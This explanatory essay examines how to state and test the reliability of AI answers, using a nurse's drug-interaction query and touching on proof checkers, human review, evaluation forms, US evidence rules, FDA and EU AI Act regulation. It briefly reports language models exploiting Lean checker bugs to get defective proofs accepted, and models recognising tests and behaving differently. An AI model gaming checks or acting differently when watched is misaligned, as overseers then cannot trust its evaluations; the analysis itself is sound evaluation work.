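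The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and it wouldn't stay fixed if a model searched for flaws in the checker. The security firm Trail of Bits found one while using GPT-5.6 to review code, as it describes in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Lean had two versions of a function that cuts out a piece of text, and in one extreme case the first returned nothing while the other returned the whole text. This mismatch produced a contradiction, from which anything can be proved, so Lean put its blue check marks beside a nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The problem was visible in the list of axioms, which had a fourth entry.

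That bug was outside the kernel, but in July 2026 Lean's developers fixed one inside it, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, though the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that it didn't affect the comparator check. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) warns that language models have already used such bugs to get defective proofs accepted, but still recommends that mathematicians supply formal versions of results they obtain with AI. This seems right, because even an imperfect checker is far better than a tired referee at checking a long and unfamiliar argument.

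### What the theorem says

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that, under certain conditions, a continuous function has a point where it is at least as high as it is anywhere else. Swapping two phrases turns this into "for every point, there is a point where the function is at least as high", which is trivially true because the second point can be the same as the first. Lean would accept a proof of the swapped version, and a careless reader might think it had checked the original theorem. In a pilot study of graduate-level mathematics, 19% of the formal statements an AI system produced differed in meaning from the original in some way.

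The share of mistaken statements could be much higher among proved theorems, because mistaken statements are often easier to prove. Suppose 19% of statements are mistaken, and a model can prove half of those but only 5% of the faithful ones. Then 70% of its proofs would be of mistaken statements, even though all the proofs are valid.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 formal statements, many of them unsolved problems. The maintainers have corrected 291 that didn't match what their writers intended. They regularly run automated provers on the collection, and when people inspect the results, they mostly find mistaken statements and not new mathematics, so an unexpectedly easy proof is a useful warning that the statement may be mistaken.

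It also helps to settle the statement before anyone has a proof, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the proof. When OpenAI formalized its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, it used the collection's existing statement with only minor changes to things like notation.

In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), the website Go Check Yourself examined the formal statement in detail. The open question concerned Hilbert spaces, where angles make sense as well as lengths. Mathematicians had found counterexamples in the more general Banach spaces in the 1980s, so a statement about those would have been provable but not new. The audit confirmed that the statement is about Hilbert spaces. It also replayed the proof through three separately written kernels.

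People still have to be reliable, though only at comparing a short formal statement with an ordinary one. But "these two drugs are safe for this patient" isn't a theorem, so the hospital needs other checks.

### Looking it up, or asking another model

Looking things up can greatly reduce how often a model invents claims. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, the rate of invented claims fell from 19.7% to 4.7% when the model received the reference entries that exactly matched its question.

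A lookup makes a poor check, however, if the model already used the same source. If the model's two errors on the rare pairs it looked up came from misreading the database, a pharmacist who opens the same entries will catch them. If they came from misprints, which only a different source would expose, the pharmacist will see that the model and the database agree and will approve both wrong answers, so the rate stays at 90%.

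The reviewer also has to look things up. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI reviewers checked drafts that sometimes contained a wrong figure. When the reviewers were correctly told that 30% of drafts were defective, they looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure reached the client. When they were told that the rate was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of cases. Across the experiment, reviewers corrected the error in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it. In all 16 reviews where they missed an error, they had never looked at such a line.

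A success rate for the wrong process type can therefore weaken the pharmacist's check as well as mislead the nurse. A pharmacist who has heard that the model is right 90% of the time may approve its answers about rare drug pairs without checking them carefully, even though those answers are usually wrong.

Asking a second model is cheaper than asking a pharmacist, but the second model may make the same errors as the first. Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and the nurse believes an answer only when they agree. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so 94% of the agreed answers are right. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are right 72% of the time and both are wrong 12% of the time, so only 86% of the agreed answers are right. If their errors are perfectly correlated, the models always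 agree and 80% of the answers are right, the same as with one model.

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents collect and analyse hundreds of studies, then had an agent from a different model family check samples of the work. The agents largely agreed, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that models from different families may still make similar errors. An evaluator has to test two models on the same questions to find out how often they fail together.

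### Whether people catch the errors

Human reviewers make somewhat different mistakes from a model, but seeing its answer can lead them to repeat its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

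Even the experts gave a wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. If a pharmacist approved 54.5% of the model's wrong answers about rare pairs and 95% of its right ones, only about 36% of the approved answers would be right. This figure is only an illustration, because the radiologists chose among several categories while a pharmacist would answer yes or no, and the experiment was designed to win the radiologists' trust first. But it does show why knowing that an expert reviewed an answer isn't enough to tell how likely the answer is to be right.

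Other studies are more encouraging about human review. In a randomized trial of an AI system for heart patients, general cardiologists reported that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant fabrications. According to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists overseeing the system usually caught these fabrications, and the cardiologists and system together made fewer errors overall. *For the record* reports that clinicians' review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions may be harder to catch because reviewers have to notice what is missing.

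One likely reason for the difference is how easy the errors are to check. A clinician correcting a note remembers the conversation, while a pharmacist may know nothing about a rare pair of drugs. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra work.

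*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research that found people rely less blindly on AI if they have to decide before they see its answer. The hospital could therefore have its pharmacists write down their own opinion first and then compare it with the model's. A pharmacist who does this is much closer to an independent check than one who clicks "approve".

### Better together than apart

Catching some errors isn't enough to make a reviewer worth having, because reviewers also overrule right answers. Suppose one overrules 10% of the model's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and the questions are all yes-or-no, so that overruling a wrong answer makes it right. The results for the nurse's model are

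common pairs: 0.94 × 90% + 0.06 × 50% = 87.6%

rare pairs: 0.24 × 90% + 0.76 × 50% = 59.6%.

The same reviewer makes the final answers less accurate for common drug pairs and much more accurate for rare ones. If a hospital reviewed every answer, its answers would become less accurate for the common pairs, which make up four out of five drug questions.

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 1,955 experimental results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people did better with AI than without it, by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. The results varied a great deal across studies. An earlier analysis by the same team, mostly of older kinds of AI, suggests why. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that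 the combination beat the better of the two by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was better alone, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was.

People and AI did better together when they divided the work. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense for the hospital to let the model handle common pairs and send rare ones to a pharmacist.

Some combinations of person and model do better than either alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people working with a language model to manage stock did about 10% better than the better of the two alone. The nurse's case is closer to *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, in which pharmacists looked for 90 errors and other drug-related problems in 40 invented patient cases. With a model's help, they were 32% more accurate than without it, and more accurate than the model alone. Even with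 its help, they missed a third of the problems that could have caused serious harm.

A person and an AI achieve complementarity when they perform better together than either does alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* treats complementarity as one piece of evidence that the joint process is reliable, but as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. A nurse who always believed a model that made no mistakes would be using a perfectly reliable process, even though the two together could not outperform the model alone. If a nurse alone were right about 30% of rare pairs, the model about 24% and the two together about 40%, they would achieve complementarity but still be wrong most of the time.

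People can measure complementarity only afterwards, on cases whose answers they know, and an overall gain can hide losses on particular groups of cases. For a process reliabilist, justification depends on the combination's own success rate. Comparing that rate with each partner's mainly helps the hospital judge whether the partnership is worth its cost.

### Users, stakes and institutions

In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue more broadly that computational reliabilism is wrong to call a computation reliable by itself, because a belief also depends on how the user interprets the result. In their example, a robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%". A beginner may conclude that it is certainly a door, while somebody who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process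 for one person and an unreliable one for another.

They apply this to a rescue robot that maps radiation for the police. The map covers only radiation from solid objects, and strong gamma rays can hide other kinds of radiation. A police officer who doesn't know this may mistake a contaminated laboratory for a safe one, even when the map works as designed. So an evaluator should test the robot with the officers who will use it, after the training they will actually get.

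Schmidt and Blatt also think that the threshold for reliability rises with the stakes. Your memory that the bank is open on Saturdays may be reliable enough if a mistake would mean a small fine, but not if it would be disastrous. Some philosophers reply that high stakes change what you should do, but not whether your belief is justified. The hospital can act sensibly without settling this. A process that is right 75% of the time is good enough for deciding which questions to send to the pharmacist first, but far from good enough for giving a patient two drugs.

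Few users can assess any of this themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. Developers would have to describe the system's main parts and design choices to the certifiers, along with the problems they expect and what they have done about them. The certificate would cover how people use the system and what training they need, as well as the technology.

This is a good division of labour, but certifiers face the generality problem too. A certifier can truthfully describe what it tested as "reliable for trained nurses" or "reliable for the average user", and the two descriptions can have different success rates. Including users in the process gives the evaluator one more way to choose too broad a type.

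### Telling a real check from a nominal one

A check is nominal if it passes wrong answers about as readily as right ones. The check in the second row of the table above is nominal because it stopped 5% of each, which left the proportion of right answers unchanged. An evaluator can test for this by slipping wrong answers in among the right ones and seeing which ones the check stops. The audit of the invariant subspace proof tested its own tools this way. For instance, it removed from the theorem the condition that the subspace be closed, which makes the statement false, and confirmed that Lean then rejected the proof.

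The planted errors should resemble the ones the model makes. *Counting the Bandages* cites evidence that planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are, perhaps because invented mistakes are often cruder than real ones. The hospital could plant wrong answers the model has already given about rare pairs.

Records also help. If the pharmacist's computer shows that nobody opened a reference before approving an answer, the approval probably added little. It also matters what happens when an answer fails review. If the nurse sees the model's answer immediately and the pharmacist's objection arrives an hour later, the check isn't part of the process that produced the nurse's belief, however good the pharmacist is.

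Sometimes the approval rate is enough to show that a reviewer is missing errors. Suppose the pharmacist approves 98 of every 100 answers about rare pairs. Only about 24 of the 100 are right, so at least 74 of the 76 wrong ones must have passed. A check that passed 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones would approve only about 30 of the 100. On common pairs, the same check would approve about 90 of every 100, so a high approval rate there is no reason to worry.

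## Stating the process type in evaluations and oversight rules

After the hospital has tested the model, the nurses and the pharmacist, someone has to write down the result for people who weren't involved. "90% reliable" is too vague, because it could describe either the model's score on everything or its score on rare pairs with a lookup. The written claim should specify which answers it covers, so that a stranger can collect new ones and test the figure again.

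### A form for the claim

A form with eight entries can do this. The table shows the form completed for both 90% figures, with invented details where the example so far gives none.

| Entry | The overall score | Rare pairs with a lookup |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Version 4.2 | Version 4.2 |
| Settings and tools | Default settings, drug database connected | The same, and the log shows that the model looked the pair up before answering |
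| Kind of question | Anything in the vendor's test | Whether two drugs are safe together, if fewer than fifty patients in the country took both last year |
| Users and their wording | No users; the vendor's wording | No users; one standard sentence |
| Checks applied afterwards | None | None |
| Success rate, with 95% interval | 9,000 of 10,000, or 90% (89% to 91%) | 18 of 20, or 90% (70% to 97%); without a lookup, 6 of 80 |
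| Source of the cases | Questions the vendor chose | Random draw from prescribing records, graded by pharmacists |
| What ends the claim | A new version of the model | A new version of the model, a new database, or a different sentence |

Filling in the entry on users shows that the second claim doesn't strictly cover the nurse's answer, because the nurse typed the question in their own words and the evaluator tested only one standard sentence. Both figures also describe the AI's answers and not nurses' beliefs, since no nurse took part in either test.

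To use the form, a reader compares each entry with the case at hand. Where they differ, the reader needs a reason to think the difference doesn't affect the success rate. For example, the nurse working nights probably doesn't affect it, but the ward's move to version 4.3 may affect it a great deal.

The form doesn't solve the generality problem, because a vendor can choose a process type that makes its system look reliable and still fill in every entry truthfully. But the vendor has to put that choice in writing, where a buyer can object to it.

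### Setting the bar by the stakes

So far the 85% threshold has only been an example. If the nurse is deciding whether to act on the answer, the threshold should depend on what there is to gain and lose. Suppose acting on a right answer gains 1, acting on a wrong one costs 3, and doing nothing gains and costs nothing. With a success rate of p, the average result of acting is

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3,

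which is positive when p is above 75%. In general, if a right answer gains g and a wrong one costs c, it is worth acting when p is above c / (g + c). A threshold of 85% therefore suits a decision in which a wrong answer costs about 5.7 times what a right one gains.

| Process type | Reliability | Average result of acting | Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any question put to the model | 90% | +0.6 | Yes |
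| Drug-interaction questions | 80% | +0.2 | Yes |
| Drug interactions, rare pairs | 24% | −2.04 | No |
| The nurse's own question, in ten equivalent wordings | 60% | −0.6 | No |
| Rare pairs, log shows a database lookup | 90% | +0.6 | Yes |

For the same answer and the same patient, three of the rates meet the bar for acting and two don't. Someone who sees the rates and the bar together can pick whichever process type permits what they already wanted to do. The hospital should therefore specify the process type in a written rule before comparing its rate with the bar.

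Sometimes the stakes make the choice of process type unimportant. All five rates favour acting on the answer if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about a third of the benefit from a right one, and none does if the harm is more than nine times the benefit. If a drug combination could kill the patient and would otherwise save an hour's discomfort, a person can decide to phone someone to check without first settling the generality problem.

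The option to phone the pharmacist also changes the calculation for ordinary cases, because doing nothing is rarely the only alternative to acting. Suppose the pharmacist is always right, and time and delay reduce the value of calling by 0.2, to 0.8. Acting without calling is better only if 4p − 3 is more than 0.8, which means a success rate above 95%. None of the nurse's five rates is that high. If the pharmacist is busy and the delay reduces the value by 0.5, the threshold drops to 87.5%, and both 90% rates are above it.

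The model's two possible answers may need different reliability thresholds. A patient may be poisoned if the model wrongly calls a drug pair safe, but will usually just miss a useful drug if it wrongly calls a pair unsafe. Suppose 12 of the 20 lookups led to the answer "safe", ten of them correctly, and all eight "unsafe" answers were correct. The overall rate is still 90%, but "safe" answers are correct only 83% of the time. The form should then give a separate rate for each answer.

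The interval for lookups also extends below the 75% bar because there are only 20 cases. A nurse who has to decide now can reasonably go by the best estimate, but a hospital writing a rule for thousands of answers has time to test more lookups first. An error in the hospital's estimate would affect every decision made under the rule.

### Evidence in American courts

Courts face a similar choice when someone wants a jury to hear an AI system's conclusion. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 already requires expert witnesses to show that their methods, including any AI they use, are reliable. But according to law professor Jeffrey Bellin's abstract, posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no rule squarely prevents a non-expert witness, such as a police officer, from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

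Proposed Rule 707 would apply the standards of Rule 702 to the output itself. The first version covered all "machine-generated" evidence. Most people who commented on that term thought it too broad, so the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) narrowed the rule to AI. Under the revised draft, whoever offers the evidence must show that reliable methods produced it and were reliably applied to the facts of the case. This would ordinarily require an expert, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

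Under the draft, the process must be reliable for the relevant kind of case. In the accompanying note, the committee expects judges to consider whether anyone has validated the process "in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case at hand", and whether the training data represent the population involved. A high overall score wouldn't be enough. The committee also warns against "function creep", which means using a system for unintended purposes.

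But the draft leaves judges to decide which similarities count. One example the committee has used, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, is an AI diagnostic report offered in a malpractice case to show that a doctor missed something. Similarly, if the patient is harmed and sues, the hospital's lawyer might offer the nurse's answer as proof that the drugs were safe together. The patient's lawyer could argue that the relevant tests are those on rare pairs, where the model is right 24% of the time, and the hospital's lawyer could argue that they are the tests on rare pairs with a lookup. Both sets of tests resemble the case. The judge should prefer the second, because the lookup is known to affect the success rate and the log shows that it happened, but the draft contains no principle that requires this choice.

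It also sets no figure for a low error rate. The person offering the evidence has to show that the method is more likely than not to be reliable, which is different from showing that the answer is more likely than not to be true. Suppose a judge counts a method as reliable if it is right at least 85% of the time. If all success rates were equally likely before the test, 18 right answers out of 20 would make it about 63% likely that the true rate is at least 85%. The hospital would pass, but it would take a considerable risk by relying on the same evidence on the ward.

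Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule to cover what AI told a witness. The rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. The committee thinks the existing rule probably doesn't apply to AI, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin argues that the hearsay framework is good at separating statements that courts should admit from those they shouldn't. Its exceptions work rather like process types chosen in advance. For example, courts admit records that a business routinely keeps, because people usually keep such records carefully. But these exceptions are based on how people behave, so courts would need new evidence before assuming that an AI's routine output deserves the same trust.

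Neither proposal is law. The committee decided in May 2026 not to publish the revised rule for comment yet, and to consult technical experts in the autumn about whether a rule is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version more than three years away. Law360's later article *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, if a lay witness repeats an AI's answer, a court may have no clear rule requiring anyone to identify the process type.

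### Medical devices and their intended use

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States largely by intended use, meaning what the manufacturer offers the device for. The nurse's software might fall outside these rules, because software that supports a health professional's decisions isn't a device if it meets four criteria. One is that the software supports the professional's judgement without replacing it, and CITI Program lists drug-interaction alerts among the examples that typically meet this criterion. Another, according to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, is that the software must be intended to let professionals review the basis for its recommendations themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

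This last criterion describes a process that includes the nurse's own judgement. If the model looks a pair up, it could show the nurse the database entry to check. Without a lookup, the nurse may have nothing to review except the model's own explanation. Lookups, which raised reliability from 7.5% to 90%, therefore also make the legal criterion easier to meet. However, the criterion concerns what the software is meant to enable, and a nurse who never opens the entry is still relying on the model.

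If the software does count as a device, the FDA examines it at the level of the task. A manufacturer might define the intended use as "advising nurses on drug interactions", a task on which the model is right 80% of the time. An evaluation at that level could miss the model's failures on rare drug pairs unless the evaluators scored those pairs separately.

The FDA also lets manufacturers get planned updates authorized in advance. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe the changes, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarizes when a change still requires a new application.

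Three FDA officials, Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale (2025), illustrate the approach in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, a webinar on an earlier edition of the guidance. In their example, an imaging system highlights possible cancers with the help of a drug. Its plan allows the manufacturer to make detection faster as long as sensitivity (the share of diseased cases the system classifies correctly) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it classifies correctly) stay above levels fixed beforehand. Retraining makes the system 20% faster and leaves its accuracy statistically equivalent, so the manufacturer doesn't need to submit a new application. It does need to submit one to use the system with a different dose of the drug, because the plan doesn't mention that change.

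Planned changes must keep the device within its intended use, and a plan applies only to the version of the device it came with. Manufacturers should also specify whether a change will apply everywhere or only locally. This matters for reliability claims because two hospitals could buy the same product and, after local changes, use different processes. Plans can also include narrower process types. One example from Paulsen and colleagues is retraining a device on more data about a particular patient group so that the FDA can authorize it for that group.

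These rules suit software with one job better than a language model that will answer almost anything. HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) explains that generative AI devices can perform many tasks and give different responses to similar inputs. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how it might regulate such devices. According to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), the paper includes 26 questions for the public and isn't even draft guidance. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that it drew more than 500 comments.

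The FDA suggests assessing a device's competence by testing it on benchmarks and then confirming the results in clinical use, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*. It also suggests that developers could file information about a foundation model, the general-purpose model on which others build devices. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a file wouldn't authorize the model for any particular use, and that each device's sponsor would still have to show that their device is safe and effective. This seems right, since a model's overall record provides almost no evidence about its success rate on rare drug pairs.

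The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports basing a device's risk on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, though the Chamber wants the FDA to refine both factors. The second factor corresponds to the harm from a wrong answer in the calculation above. Independence determines how many wrong answers do any harm, since no nurse or pharmacist can catch a mistake when a model orders drugs by itself. But a regulator could assess both factors correctly and still use the wrong success rate for the device.

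### Accuracy under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires "high-risk" systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers must state in the instructions for use what that level is and how they measured it. Software like the nurse's could be high-risk if European law treats it as a medical device that an outside body must assess.

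Like the FDA, the Act selects the task, because its accuracy standard depends on the system's intended purpose. That purpose is more detailed than a short label, since it includes the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies. The instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people. A provider that knew about the rare pairs would struggle to justify a single figure of 80%.

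The Act doesn't specify what level of accuracy is appropriate or which measure to use. Its requirement about groups concerns people, not drugs, so a provider might report results for older patients and leave out rare drug pairs. It has no specific requirement to test a question in several wordings. But high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and the hospital needs a log of lookups to separate the 90% from the 7.5%. Providers must also design systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, though those people may still miss errors.

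The Act originally scheduled most of the high-risk duties to begin in August 2026, and those for systems in products such as medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Little practice yet shows how precisely regulators will expect providers to describe what an accuracy figure covers.

### When an update makes a new process

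A claim about version 4.2 doesn't automatically apply to version 4.3. Under Lyons's rule, an update that changes only the logo doesn't change the process type, because the algorithm and parameters stay the same. Retraining the model probably creates a new type, and so might new instructions that make it consult the database less often. These updates may all look the same to the nurse.

An update can even improve the success rate for a narrow type while making the task as a whole go worse. Suppose version 4.3 is right 95% of the time on rare pairs when it uses the database, but does so for only one rare pair in ten instead of one in five. If its unaided answers are no better than before, its rate for all rare pairs is

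0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 7.5% = 16%,

down from 24%. A vendor could truthfully announce that lookups had become more reliable. The hospital would find out about the decline only if the claim also covered how often lookups happen.

A plan like the FDA's can keep a claim applicable after updates by making it cover any version that passes a stated test. But the test has to be demanding enough. If passing means getting at least 18 of 20 answers right, a version whose true rate is 75% has a 9% chance of passing. If a developer tries ten such versions, each on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is 62%. A larger test and a limit on the number of attempts would both help. The FDA officials' list of things a plan should cover includes keeping the test data separate from the retraining data, which prevents a developer from passing by training on the answers.

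Many hospitals use models that run on the developer's computers, where an update can happen overnight. The log should record the exact model version that produced each answer, so that people can tell when a claim no longer applies. The process can also change while the model stays the same. The database gets new entries, and a pair that was rare last year becomes common after a new treatment guideline. Nurses who have memorized the common pairs start asking mostly about rare ones. Version numbers don't reflect these changes, so a claim should also have an expiry date.

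### When a model recognises a test

Developers publish reports called system cards alongside new models, describing the results of tests done before release. In 2026, several system cards reported that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Most of these findings concern conduct, such as whether a model deceives people or breaks rules when nobody seems to be watching. They don't establish that a model's accuracy about drugs also changes during tests, but that possibility makes any accuracy figure based only on tests less reliable.

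For a reliabilist, "answers given in what looks like a test" and "answers given on a ward" could be two process types with different rates. Suppose the nurse's model takes more care when a question looks like part of a test, and that on the ward it looks up only one rare pair in twenty. Its rate there would be

0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 7.5% = 12%,

half the 24% that the evaluator measured. The rate for answers with a logged lookup could still be 90%, since the log shows whether the model took that extra care with this particular answer. Defining the type by something the hospital can observe in every case gives it some protection. That protection fails if the model also copies database entries less carefully when it doesn't suspect a test.

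Evaluators can make tests more realistic by including nurses' abbreviations and half-finished sentences, but they can't be sure that the model won't detect the test. Even if its trace doesn't mention a test, the model may have detected one. It is better to grade a random sample of answers that nurses have already received. The model can't have had information about which answers would later be checked, although it could still behave differently if it had evidence that any might be. The hospital can also compare simple statistics from the test and the ward without grading any answers. Something is wrong if, for example, the model looked up 20 of 100 rare pairs in the test but only 50 of 1,000 on the ward.

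### What oversight costs at each level

Approving a model once, at release, is cheap for the hospital because thousands of buyers can share the cost. It is a sensible way to exclude models that are poor at nearly everything, but it can't protect the nurse, because rare pairs have little effect on the overall score.

Approval by use takes more work, most of it grading answers, which the hospital can identify from the log. If a pharmacist needs ten minutes per answer, grading the 200 lookups needed for a useful interval takes about 33 hours, and grading another 100 answers without a lookup takes about 17. With four major updates a year, the total is about 200 hours, which a large hospital could spare but a small clinic probably couldn't. Hospitals that use the same version and the same database could share the work. Even then, approval by use misses kinds of cases that nobody thought to separate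 and anything that changes between tests.

Spot checks can catch some of those changes, but they are less sensitive than people might expect. Suppose a pharmacist grades 50 randomly chosen drug-interaction answers a month, which takes a little over eight hours. If the database connection fails and every lookup stops, the overall success rate falls from 80% to 76.7%. The pharmacist should then find about 12 wrong answers a month instead of ten, a difference nobody would notice. But if nurses ask 1,000 of these questions a month, the log should contain about 40 lookups of rare pairs a month, and their disappearance would be obvious within days. Hospitals should automatically monitor whatever determines the process type and reserve the pharmacist's time for questions that need expert judgment.

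Some of that time could go to checking single questions in several wordings. The pharmacist has to work out the right answer only once, so grading ten wordings takes little more time than grading one. This method finds questions like the nurse's, but only among the few that someone chooses to check.

Having people read the trace of every answer takes more time than any other kind of oversight. At three minutes each, a thousand traces a month would take 50 hours, and the reviewer would still miss any influence on an answer that doesn't appear in its trace. It makes more sense to read the traces of answers that failed a spot check. If several of them show the AI confusing drugs with similar names, the reviewer has found a possible new type, "pairs with a similarly named alternative", which the hospital can define in writing and test on new cases.
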